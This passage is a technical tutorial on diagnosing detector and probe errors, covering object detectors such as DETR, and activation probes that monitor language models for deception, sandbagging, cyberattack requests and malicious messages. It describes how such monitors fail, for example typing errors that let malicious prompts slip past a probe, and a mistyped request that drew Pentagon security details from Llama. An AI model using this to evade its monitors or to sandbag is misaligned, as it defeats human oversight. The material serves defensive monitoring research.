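People can also see things that the features do not contain. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that their judges were worse than DPM at recognising people because humans readily imagine figures in abstract drawings. This tendency could make an inverted false alarm look more like a person than its HOG vector is. The sea-water picture carries a similar risk, since anyone who knows that the detector reported a car is likely to look for one.

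Choosing the top-scoring false alarms adds to the resemblance. DPM's score is high when the HOG vector has a large component along the learned weights. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted the positive part of those weights, the pictures often resembled the category. A top-scoring false alarm will therefore tend to contain some of the same pattern, whether the features or the weights are at fault. It could still differ from real cars in a way that DPM gives too little weight.

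The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the recognition study. Across the 20 PASCAL categories, people's accuracy on the inversions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the average precision of a leading HOG detector. People and the detector learned in very different ways, so the HOG features they shared are a natural explanation for the correlation.

However, a rank correlation compares only the order of the categories. The correlation would still be 0.77 if people's accuracy doubled in every category, so it cannot show that the detector had reached the limit of its features. Small or partly hidden objects could also make a category hard for both people and the detector. And a pattern across 20 category averages does not identify the cause of any single false alarm.

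The human study counts against the broadest version of the claim. People did better than DPM on chairs, even though the pictures they saw contained less information than the HOG vectors. The vectors must have held some information about chairs that DPM didn't use but that a better learning algorithm could, in principle, have used. The claim remains plausible for cars. Detectors improved greatly once learned features replaced HOG, as Vondrick and colleagues expected, but the newer detectors also used a different learning algorithm and usually a different amount of training data. To test the claim directly, one could keep HOG fixed, add many examples of water and other frequent false alarms to the training set, and see which errors remain.

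### An example with a deception probe

The same procedure works for a probe, using texts. In an invented example, a user gives a language model a novel's plot and asks for a one-sentence summary. The model answers truthfully, "It follows a clerk who lied about his age." A deception probe averages its token scores over the answer and flags the answer if the average is above 0.5.

The ten tokens, including the full stop, score 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 2.9, 1.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of 0.70. The highest scores are at "lied" (2.9) and "about" (1.6). Without those two, the average would be 0.31, so the engineer starts with the activation h at "lied".

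Suppose the texts that best match h describe a nurse who lied about her training and a soldier who faked his papers. Like the model's answer, both texts report someone else's lie, which suggests that the model represented the sentence correctly. Suppose also that a search for texts matching the probe's weights w finds a court report on perjury, an advice column about an unfaithful husband and a politician's false denial. All three involve the subject of lying, but only the denial is itself a lie, so the probe may have learned to respond to the topic.

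To test this, she writes minimal pairs, texts that differ in only one respect. She changes the topic while keeping the answer true or false as before, or changes whether the answer is true while keeping the topic. Since the plot is in the prompt, she can make the same answer false by editing the plot. She also adds an instruction to inform the reader in the truthful versions and to mislead the reader in the false ones, because a false answer could otherwise be a mistake.

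| Plot in the prompt | Model's answer | True? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk lies about his age | "It follows a clerk who lied about his age." | Yes | 0.72 |
| The clerk writes about his age | "It follows a clerk who wrote about his age." | Yes | 0.20 |
| The clerk lies about his name | "It follows a clerk who lied about his age." | No | 0.76 |
| The clerk writes about his name | "It follows a clerk who wrote about his age." | No | 0.24 |

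Changing "lied" to "wrote" lowers the score by 0.52, whether or not the answer is true. Making the answer deceptive raises the score by only 0.04. The probe therefore responds mainly to the topic, and it also misses the deception in the last row.

A further version, "a clerk who never lied about his age", keeps the word but removes the lie. If the score stays near 0.7, the probe is probably responding to the word itself. If it falls to 0.2, the probe is responding to the event in the story. She should repeat the test with other stories and verbs, because a single set of sentences can have peculiarities.

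The fix is to train a new probe on truthful texts about lying, labelled honest, and on deceptive texts that never mention lying, labelled deceptive. If the new probe uses the same activations and correctly classifies new examples of both kinds, the activations contained the information needed to tell them apart.

Real deception probes don't necessarily have this fault. Natarajan and colleagues found that their probes detected intent rather than patterns specific to the content. An engineer should therefore test whether the topic caused the false alarm, even when the probe fires on a token as suggestive as "lied".

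### False alarms in misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues measured how often their cyberattack probes raised false alarms on several kinds of harmless input. One kind, hard negatives, consists of harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw or to check code for vulnerabilities. The table gives the percentage of harmless inputs that each classifier flagged.

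| Classifier | Short coding requests | Short security questions | Security conversations | Very long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe (a learned weighted average) | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% |
| Probe trained with attention, highest token scores | 1.88% | 17.45% | 70.49% | 43.97% |
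| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% |

All the probes flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding requests, even though their training data included hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, flagged more of the short questions than most of the probes did. Some of the false alarms may therefore come from the task, since attackers and defenders ask similar things, or from the labels, since Kramár and colleagues suspect some labelling errors in their data.

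The threshold also contributes. They chose it to minimise a weighted error on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks, so one percentage point of these false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They gave hard negatives a weight of only 2 because they considered occasional alarms on them acceptable. But the validation data contained no hard negatives, so the choice of threshold didn't reflect how often the probe would flag a question like the one about Equifax. An engineer with such a false alarm should check how far the score exceeds the threshold before inverting any activations.

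The last column shows false alarms that come from the way a probe combines its token scores. Kramár and colleagues made these prompts by surrounding harmless coding requests with open-source code, and the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Probes trained with attention flagged none of them when they used the weighted average, but 44% when they used the highest token scores. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but gives every token a chance to cause an alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. In such a case, the text around the highest-scoring token may be ordinary, and changing how the scores are combined would help more than adding new features.

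### Shortcuts in deception probes

The third pattern has been the main concern in recent work on deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight previously published linear probes on datasets that reverse a correlation the probes could have learned. In one dataset, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to associate honesty with following instructions will flag the true answer as a lie.

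Another dataset makes false answers more probable than true ones by showing the model earlier questions answered wrongly and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to state that belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues also asked three language models to play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the original data, every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. When they placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, many of the probes failed. This test applies the idea of the minimal pairs above to a dataset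 of 8,916 responses.

Their results also depend on what counts as a lie. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its ordinary assistant role, so a speech it gives as a flat-earther is a lie even if the user asked for it. A company that runs a role-playing service would probably call an alarm on that speech false. When the disagreement is about the definition, the fix is to change the labels.

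To fix the shortcuts, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on elementary facts and on added examples where the answer conflicts with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests. Because it was still linear, this is good evidence that the composition of the training data caused at least some of the earlier failures.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a test for shortcuts based on style. It rescores 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. It also compares the probe with a classifier that uses only word counts. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may have learned little more than vocabulary.

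### When the decision rule is at fault

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) give evidence that a probe's errors came from its decision rule. They trained the probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Its AUROC was 0.606, not far above guessing. They then trained a second probe on the sandbagging examples, using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. It reached 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed to detect sandbagging.

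Next, they trained a probe on the role-playing data again, but let it use only about 14 of the 100 directions. With the right 14, the AUROC on sandbagging rose to 0.832. The activations and training data were the same as for the first probe, so the difference came from restricting the directions. However, finding the right 14 required labelled sandbagging examples, which an engineer may not have.

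Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose the directions from verbal descriptions. For each of the 100 directions, a language model read the eight training texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated how well it would apply to other kinds of deception. Limiting the probe to the 19 directions with the best ratings raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The descriptions helped to repair the probe, but they covered directions in the training data, so explaining a particular false alarm would still require the activation from that case.

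Adding negative examples is a simpler repair, with modest benefits. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and either equally few negatives or hundreds more. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the extra negatives raised the detection rate of the best probes by an average of 9.3 percentage points on spam emails and 3.4 on an honesty benchmark. They lowered it by 3.1 points on text-message spam, which was not in the training data. Large numbers of ordinary negatives may therefore not protect a probe against unfamiliar inputs.

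### From one case to a recurring cause

A confirmed explanation of the stall may apply to one photograph or to hundreds. To find out which, the engineer can group the detector's errors and look for a common cause in the group that contains the stall. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan et al., 2025) presents a system that does this for object detectors and writes an explanation for each group.

For every error, VISLIX crops the box and a region twice its size, to include the surroundings. BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text, turns both crops into vectors. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups among the vectors and leaves out isolated errors. In one of the paper's illustrations, the box of a false alarm contains three barrels, and the wider crop shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.

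A second model, LLaVA, answers questions about each crop, such as what the main object is and whether anything hides it. GPT-3.5 can send LLaVA up to ten more questions before writing a probable cause for the error. It then summarises the most typical explanations in each group.

On a car detector with 186 false alarms and 209 misses, VISLIX found 13 groups. One consisted mainly of errors involving motorcycles, and only 12% of its detections were correct. Another came from airports, where the detector mistook parts of trucks and aeroplanes for cars. An expert who looked at this group noticed that some of the "false alarms" were real cars that the labeller had missed. In a separate test on a bird classifier, VISLIX found a group of towhees, which are land birds, that the dataset labelled as waterbirds.

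Six engineers and researchers who work on driver assistance and automated driving rated the explanations. They agreed with 65%, were neutral about 21% and disagreed with 14%. More than 14% of the explanations could be wrong, because the experts judged them from the pictures, and an explanation that fits a picture may not be the reason for the detector's output. VISLIX's explanation for one group of dog detections was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for dogs. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the towels and pillows hid parts of real dogs. The system also misread very small boxes.

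These explanations are only hypotheses about the detector, because other models produce the groups and the text without using its activations. BLIP-2 may put two barrels and a motorcycle in different groups even if the detector gives them nearly the same features. To explain the detector's own errors, an engineer should cluster its stored vectors, generate matching inputs for several members of a group, and repeat the experiment that confirmed the cause at the stall. If 36 of 200 false alarms fall in the same group, and painting out the awning removes 27 of those, the shortcut accounts for at least 27 of the 200.

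She also has to include correct detections. One expert suspected that snow caused errors and searched for it in VISLIX. The resulting group had 5 false alarms, 8 misses, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which corresponds to only 3 correct detections. Precision and recall for the whole detector were both about 0.8. But the search covered only errors, and the program added correct detections afterwards if their vectors were close enough. A fair test of the effect of snow would start from all the snowy photographs.

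Yan and colleagues also used the groups to improve a person detector. The experts picked eight groups of its errors, including one in which horses hid riders or the detector mistook horses for people. The researchers selected training photographs that resembled these groups and trained the detector on them for one more pass. Its average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.788 when they selected by similarity between pictures, and to 0.785 when they matched photographs to the written explanations. A further pass through the original training data instead lowered it to 0.727, so the gain came from the choice of photographs. The gain might be smaller on new photographs, because the researchers used the same validation images to guide the selection and measure the result.

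Extra training of this kind usually changes both the features and the final decision rule, so the improvement does not show which one caused the errors. The engineer could find out by repeating the training with the feature layers frozen. If the errors still disappeared, the old features were good enough.

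## Finding where a missed target was lost

Unlike a false alarm, a missed target may leave the engineer no box or score to start from. Suppose a DETR model reports one bicycle in a 640 by 480 pixel street photograph but misses a second one leaning against a hedge. There is no detection to trace back, so she marks the second bicycle's true position by hand and follows that position through the network.

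The true box runs from (320, 224) to (416, 288). DETR's backbone turns a photograph of this size into a grid of 20 by 15 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so the bicycle covers three columns and two rows, or six cells. The encoder keeps the same grid. The decoder outputs 100 query vectors that aren't tied to fixed positions, so she takes the query whose predicted box overlaps the true box most, even if its label is "no object".

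### Comparing the stages

The engineer can use the inverse modules for DETR to see what each stage kept:

1. She reconstructs the image from the backbone, encoder, decoder and prediction head, and crops each reconstruction to the true box.
2. She notes the first stage at which the bicycle is gone. If it is visible from the backbone but not from the encoder, she suspects the encoder.
3. She repeats this for a detected bicycle of similar size and contrast, against a similar background. If that one fades at the same stage, the fading does not explain why the detector missed only the other.
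4. If the missed bicycle is still visible at the last stage, she examines the final scores and the post-processing.

Rathjens and colleagues inspected DETR's misses in this way. In their examples, a bicycle and some potted plants that DETR missed began to fade in the reconstructions from the backbone and encoder, and disappeared completely in those from the decoder. They then sampled 100 misses from COCO and judged each by eye. The object visibly faded in 92 cases and did not fade in 2. The other 6 were unclear.

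They did not report the same count for detected objects, so there is nothing to compare the 92 with. If 80 of 100 detected objects also faded, fading would be weak evidence about the cause of a miss. The judges also knew that every case was a miss, which may have made them more likely to see fading. And the prediction head outputs only labels and boxes, so if none of these corresponds to the bicycle, its absence from that last reconstruction mostly shows what we already knew, that the detector missed it. The reconstructions from the backbone and encoder are more informative.

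The engineer can also inspect the layers between the stages. All the encoder's layers output grids of the same shape, so Rathjens and colleagues could feed the intermediate layers' outputs to the existing inverse modules without further training. The reconstructed images got worse the further a layer was from the one the module had learned to invert. If a bicycle fades across these layers, the cause may therefore be the inverse module rather than the detector.

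### Checking the candidates and the post-processing

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for a target that survives to the last stage, starting from the true box. It applies to detectors such as Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which refine the positions of their proposed boxes before removing duplicates. A box counts as well placed if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, and a class counts as recognised if its score is at least 0.3.

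1. If no refined box is well placed, the engineer checks the original proposals. If one of them was well placed, the refinement moved it off the object. If none was, the detector never proposed the object.
2. If a well-placed refined box has the right class, duplicate removal deleted it, usually in favour of a worse-placed box with a higher score.
3. If the well-placed boxes have only a wrong class, the detector confused the object with something else.
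4. If no class reaches 0.3 in any well-placed box, the detector took the object for background.

For example, if the best-placed box for the missed bicycle has an overlap of 0.74, a bicycle score of 0.22 and no higher score for any other class, the bicycle falls under the fourth rule, and adjusting duplicate removal could not recover it.

Miller and colleagues applied the procedure to COCO, where Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects and RetinaNet 32.7%. The table breaks down these misses.

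| What happened to the missed object | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Never proposed | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Box moved off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Taken for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Confused with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Deleted as a duplicate | 7.1% | 6.6% |

In many misses, the output contains a box that overlaps the object too little. Most of these misses were scoring errors, though they look like box placement errors. The detector had produced a well-placed box, but it scored too low or lost to a worse one.

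The share of misses due to each cause depends heavily on the photographs. On images from robots underground, 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's were objects mistaken for background. When a person rotated household objects in front of a robot, confusion with another class became the main cause, which Miller and colleagues attribute to a lack of such viewpoints in the training data. Running the procedure on her own detector's misses is therefore a better guide for an engineer than the COCO figures.

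The third rule can mislead when objects overlap. If a rider hides half the bicycle, the rider's box may overlap the bicycle's by more than 0.5. The procedure would then count this as the detector confusing the bicycle with a person, although the detector had recognised the person correctly.

More generally, the procedure never attributes a miss to the backbone, since the backbone does not itself locate or classify anything. A bicycle "taken for background" may have been represented in the features but misclassified, or it may not have been represented at all. Miller and colleagues found nearly the same shares of each type of miss with two larger backbones, but all three backbones could lack the same information.

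### Lost by the model or by the inverter

Reconstructions alone cannot show where a missed target was lost, because a target missing from a reconstruction may still be present in the activations. The bicycle's box covers 6,144 of the photograph's 307,200 pixels, or 2%, so an inverse network trained to reduce average pixel error can replace the bicycle with hedge and increase that error only slightly.

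DETR's inverter evidently leaves out objects, since DETR mostly fails to detect them even in reconstructions from its own backbone. Because DETR computes all its detections from the backbone's activations, those activations must have contained much more information about the objects than the reconstructions did.

The control is the classifier experiment from the stall, repeated at each stage. The engineer collects photographs with bicycles and makes a copy of each with the bicycle painted out. She also paints over a patch of the same size elsewhere in the original, so that the classifier can't rely on traces of editing. At the backbone and encoder, she averages the activations over the cells in the true box. At the decoder, she uses the query whose predicted box best overlaps the true one. She trains one linear classifier per stage on photographs in which DETR found the bicycle, then tests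 it on new photographs of both detected and missed bicycles. The results in the table are invented, and guessing would give 50%.

| Stage | Missed bicycle in the reconstruction | Accuracy on detected bicycles | Accuracy on missed bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Visible | 97% | 94% |
| Encoder | Absent | 96% | 91% |
| Decoder | Absent | 98% | 54% |

The classifier still finds the missed bicycles in the encoder's activations, so it was the inverter that lost them at that stage. The pictures alone would have wrongly suggested that the encoder did. In the decoder's activations, the classifier finds the detected bicycles but not the missed ones, which suggests that the model failed to pass the information from the encoder's grid to a query.

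A failed classifier is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may have had too few examples or been too simple. Its accuracy on detected bicycles helps rule out these problems. The engineer can also add some missed bicycles to the training set to see whether they differ from the detected ones in a way the classifier can learn.

Even a successful classifier has a limit, as Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show with language models in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They then used a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the altered problems from the originals. Across five set-ups with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier at the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.985.

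They checked this result in two ways that also suit the bicycle classifier. When they kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they left one kind of error, such as a wrong unit, out of the training data, the AUROC on that kind was still above 0.91.

But the same classifier could not predict whether the wrong value would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When Goel and colleagues had the model recompute the wrong step, the classifier flagged errors far less often, but the answers did not improve correspondingly. The classifier could detect the error in the model's activations, but the direction it used apparently did not determine the answer.

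Similarly, even if a classifier can find a bicycle in the encoder's output, the bicycle may be represented in a form that DETR's decoder does not use. As with a false alarm, the engineer can test this by retraining only the later stages, here the decoder and prediction head, on more examples of such bicycles.

### Predicting misses while the detector runs

These methods start from a known miss, but in a moving car nobody has marked the true boxes, so the system needs another sign that the detector may have overlooked something. Run-time introspection trains a second, smaller model to predict the detector's errors as they happen. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) propose Layer Feature Attention, a version that uses activations from several layers.

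Each label covers a whole video frame. Each detection is matched to the true box of the same class that it overlaps most, if the overlap is at least 0.5. If any true box remains unmatched, the frame counts as an error. A frame in which the detector found 15 of 16 cars therefore has the same label as one in which it found none.

The monitor takes the outputs of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50 backbone and averages each over all its cells, giving vectors of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. A learned linear step converts them to a common length. A single transformer block then combines them into one vector, giving each layer a weight that depends on the frame. A small network classifies that vector as "error" or "no error". The monitor has 1.8 million parameters.

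Keser and Knoll fine-tuned Faster R-CNN and DETR on two sets of driving images, KITTI (7,481 labelled images) and BDD100K (100,000), after grouping all objects into two classes, vehicles and people. They then froze each detector, ran it on images it had not trained on, and used its errors on those images to train the monitor. The table compares LFA with two baselines, one that uses only the detector's confidence scores and one that uses only the last backbone layer. A third baseline, which suppresses the weaker activations in the last layer, never had the highest AUROC.

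| Detector and dataset | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames not flagged, last layer | Error frames not flagged, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

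LFA had the best AUROC every time, although on BDD100K its lead over plain confidence scores was small. With DETR on KITTI, it failed to flag 21% of the error frames, more than three times as many as the last-layer monitor.

Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR making few errors on KITTI, which left the two labels unbalanced. Their figures are hard to reconcile with that explanation. The last-layer monitor flagged 94% of the error frames and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.952. If F1 refers to the error frames, the monitor's precision was 96%. With 100 error frames in 1,000, it would raise 94 correct alarms and about 4 false ones, and its AUROC could not be below 0.93. The reported 0.891 is possible only if more than half the frames contained an error. LFA's precision works out to 98%, so its threshold may have been too strict.

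#### What the attention over layers explains

LFA weights the layers differently on each dataset. With Faster R-CNN, the second block got the largest weight on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67), while the first got almost none on either. Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD100K's more varied weather and lighting make the later, more abstract features a better guide.

The weights show which layers the monitor used, which may not be the layers where the detector lost the object. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing each car, independently of the others. A frame with one car then has a 5% chance of being an error frame, and a frame with 15 cars has a 54% chance. A monitor could predict errors fairly well just by recognising crowded streets, using whichever layer showed them best. Averaging over all the cells also removes information about position, so LFA cannot show which object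 the detector missed.

Replacing the learned weights with a plain average over the layers lowered the AUROC for Faster R-CNN on KITTI only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.820. The share of unflagged error frames rose from 20% to 28%, but F1 stayed at 0.70, so LFA caught more errors with the learned weights but also raised more false alarms. Most of its advantage over the last-layer monitor seems to come from using several layers rather than from learning their weights.

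Such a monitor is most useful to an engineer for choosing which unlabelled frames to look at. Once she finds a missed object in one, she can mark its true box and go through the stages.

### Misses caused by typing errors

A probe on a language model can miss its target because it reads the activations at the wrong position. Typing errors can cause this. David and colleagues found that each error disturbs the activations strongly but only for a few tokens, in all three models they tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B).

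They then trained probes to recognise malicious messages, including harmful requests, scams and prompt injections (planted instructions meant to take over the model). The 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious, came from 29 public datasets, and the probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. With a few typing errors near the end of each message, a linear probe on the last token would miss 146 out of 1,000 malicious messages instead of 26.

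These rates use a new threshold, chosen so that the probe flags 1% of the harmless mistyped messages. At the original threshold, the typing errors caused misses more readily than false alarms. Scores fell by at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the most affected 5% of malicious messages, and rose by at least 0.185 for the most affected 5% of harmless ones.

The model itself usually still responded to the intended request despite the typos. When the researchers misspelt a request for help with a phishing email, the activation at the last token rotated by 31.6 degrees, but Llama refused in exactly the same words. Another language model compared the responses to clean and mistyped prompts and classified them as responses to the same request in 94.6% of cases.

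A small neural network applied to the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more flexible decision rule did not help. Reading more tokens reduced the loss. The table shows how many percentage points of detection rate each probe lost, first with errors near the end and then, in a harsher test, with a typing error in every second word.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
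|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Highest token scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes damage at one position but can't avoid damage spread throughout the text, whereas the last two probes can give more weight to undamaged tokens. Some misses in the harsher test may also reflect a real change in the model, because its responses often changed too. In one example, Llama refused a correctly typed question about breaking into the Pentagon, but described the building's security measures when the question was mistyped.

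#### Reading the probe further on

Because the disturbance fades within a few tokens, David and colleagues changed where they read the probe, not the kind of probe. After the model has processed the user's message, the program adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens and reads the probe at the end of that text. It then discards the text and has the model answer from the state stored at the end of the user's message, so the added text doesn't affect the answer.

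They retrained the linear probe for the new position. It detected 99.3% of malicious messages without typing errors and 98.7% with them, a loss of 0.6 points instead of 12. Keeping the old position and adding typing errors to the training data left a loss of 3.7 points. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request.

An engineer can use the same idea to diagnose one missed message. She corrects the spelling, runs the probe again, and compares the two versions' activations token by token. If they differ sharply at the token the probe reads but agree a few tokens later, the model kept the information and the probe read the wrong token. If they still differ much later, the typing error may have changed how the model interpreted the message.

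The repair is less certain on unfamiliar messages. When David and colleagues left one dataset at a time out of the training data, the last-token probe detected only 38.9% of the malicious messages in the seven datasets that contained both malicious and non-malicious messages, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The added text raised this to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered detection by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the added text. Most of the misses on new kinds of message were therefore unrelated to typing errors, and for those the engineer would have to look at the training data first. David and colleagues also tested the probes on only one model.

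## Testing whether a generated input explains the detector

Suppose the engineer has generated twenty images from the stall's activations, and most of them show a low vehicle on two dark wheels. Five checks can show whether these images support the conclusion that the detector took the barrels for wheels. Starting with the checks that take the least work, she compares the images' activations with the recorded ones, reruns the detector on the images, repeats the procedure with unrelated targets, changes the prior or the random seed, and finally predicts how the detector will handle new photographs.

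### Comparing the activations

The investigator should first run the generated input through the detector's own network. Before doing so, she should save each image as an ordinary file and reload it, because generators output fractional pixel values and most image files round them to 256 levels. The rounding may remove a match that depends on tiny differences between pixels. With text, she should save the words and tokenise them again, since the tokeniser may split them into different tokens from the ones the generator produced.

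The similarity is hard to interpret without reference values. She can crop the stall photograph slightly and run it again to get a value for nearly identical images, then run photographs of other market stalls to get one for images that share only a subject. If the crop has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original and the other stalls average 0.55, a generated image at 0.90 matches this particular stall closely, while one at 0.60 is hardly closer to it than a typical photograph of another stall.

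### Rerunning the detector

The second check is to run the complete detector on the generated input and compare the resulting label, box and score with those of the query case. Neither a close match between activations nor agreement from other networks, as in FeatInv's cross-model test, can replace this check.

The best of 64 MAEM texts reached an average centred cosine of 0.87 with the target activation. Suppose a query activation h and a generated text's activation g, both centred and scaled to length 1, have this cosine. The probe's direction w also has length 1. The query's projection, w·h, is 0.30, which is above the probe's detection threshold of 0.20.

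A cosine of 0.87 means that g and h are 29.5 degrees apart, and a projection of 0.30 means that w and h are 72.5 degrees apart. So g can be as close to w as 43.0 degrees or as far away as 102.1 degrees. The cosines of those angles are 0.73 and −0.21. The same range follows from the formula

w·g = 0.87 × 0.30 ± √(1 − 0.87²) × √(1 − 0.30²) = 0.26 ± 0.47

The generated text can therefore fall on either side of the threshold. A projection of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of 78.5 degrees from w, only 5.9 degrees more than the angle between h and w, so the cosine between g and h would have to be at least 0.995 to guarantee a detection.

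The extremes occur only if the mismatch lies entirely along the part of w that is perpendicular to h. In 5,120 dimensions, a mismatch in a random direction would nearly always leave the projection within 0.02 of 0.26, safely above the threshold. But generators tend to miss particular kinds of content. For instance, the MAEM never wrote the right three-digit code, so the mismatch could lie largely along the probe's direction if the probe had learned to respond to one code.

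An activation's length matters too, since real activations don't all have length 1. Doubling the toy activation (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) leaves its direction unchanged but raises the toy probe's score from 0.9 to 2.8.

If the activations match closely but the scores differ, comparing the original and generated inputs may show what the detector responds to. A generated input that matches only the score doesn't by itself explain the detector.

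### Random and shuffled targets

The third check tests whether the method would produce the same results for any target. The engineer first gives the generator random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. If it still draws two-wheeled vehicles, they come from the prior. She then generates images from the activations of twenty stalls that the detector handled correctly, mixes them with the images from the query case, and asks a colleague to pick out the cars without knowing which images came from the query case. If the colleague sees cars in 70% of the images from the query case and 65% of the others, the cars don't explain why only this stall caused a false alarm.

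De Schamphelaere and colleagues included controls of this kind when they used a language model judge to identify concepts from the MAEM's texts. The judge was 95.8% accurate. Its accuracy fell to zero with texts written for a different vector, below the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have been responding to what the texts said. It scored 19.5% on texts from an untrained copy of the model and 99.4% on real texts about the concept, which is about the best result the MAEM's texts could achieve.

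### Changing the prior or the seed

A strong prior can add content that the detector never encoded, and the forward-pass check may not reveal it. Suppose the detector's features record only two dark discs below a horizontal edge. Of every 1,000 images in the generator's training set that fit this description, 900 show cars, 90 show bicycles and 10 show barrels. If the generator samples in these proportions, about 18 of 20 pictures will show cars, and there is an 82% chance that none will show barrels. All twenty match the activations, and the detector may give them all the same score, even though the windscreens and number plates come entirely from the generator's training images.

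Changing the random seed gives more samples from the same prior. This helps show whether one image was a fluke or whether a pixel search stopped at a poor match, but the engineer could generate hundreds of images this way and still see mostly cars.

To test the prior, she needs a generator with a different one, such as a generator trained on household objects. If it produces pairs of buckets whose activations match the stall's as closely as the cars' did, the activations probably don't specify a car. If its best match has a cosine of only 0.60, compared with 0.90 for the cars, the activations may contain something specific to vehicles. But the second generator may simply be worse at matching activations, so she should first test both on photographs without vehicles.

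Searching a collection of real photographs is another way to change the prior. The collection also has gaps, but probably not the same ones as the generator.

### Predicting the result on new photographs

For the last check, the engineer writes down what her explanation predicts, then tests the prediction on real photographs that she didn't use to form the explanation. If two dark discs side by side are enough to cause a false alarm, barrels lying in pairs should often cause one, and single or upright barrels rarely should. She collects 30 photographs of each kind. If the detector reports a car in 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, the results support the prediction. If it reports a car in 5 of each, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the generated pictures looked convincing.

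The photographs should also distinguish her explanation from other possible explanations. If most of the paired barrels lie under awnings and most of the single ones don't, a shortcut based on awnings would explain the result equally well.

To find out whether the generated images contributed anything, the engineer can also ask for a prediction from a colleague who has seen only the original photograph and the false box. Someone who looks at two round barrels labelled "car" may well think of wheels. If the colleague's prediction is as accurate as the engineer's, she didn't need the generated images to reach her explanation.

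### Misleading feature visualisations

These checks matter because images made by activation maximisation, usually called feature visualisations, can mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. In one altered network, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 percentage points. They concluded that auditors should not rely on feature visualisations to check a model that someone else has trained.

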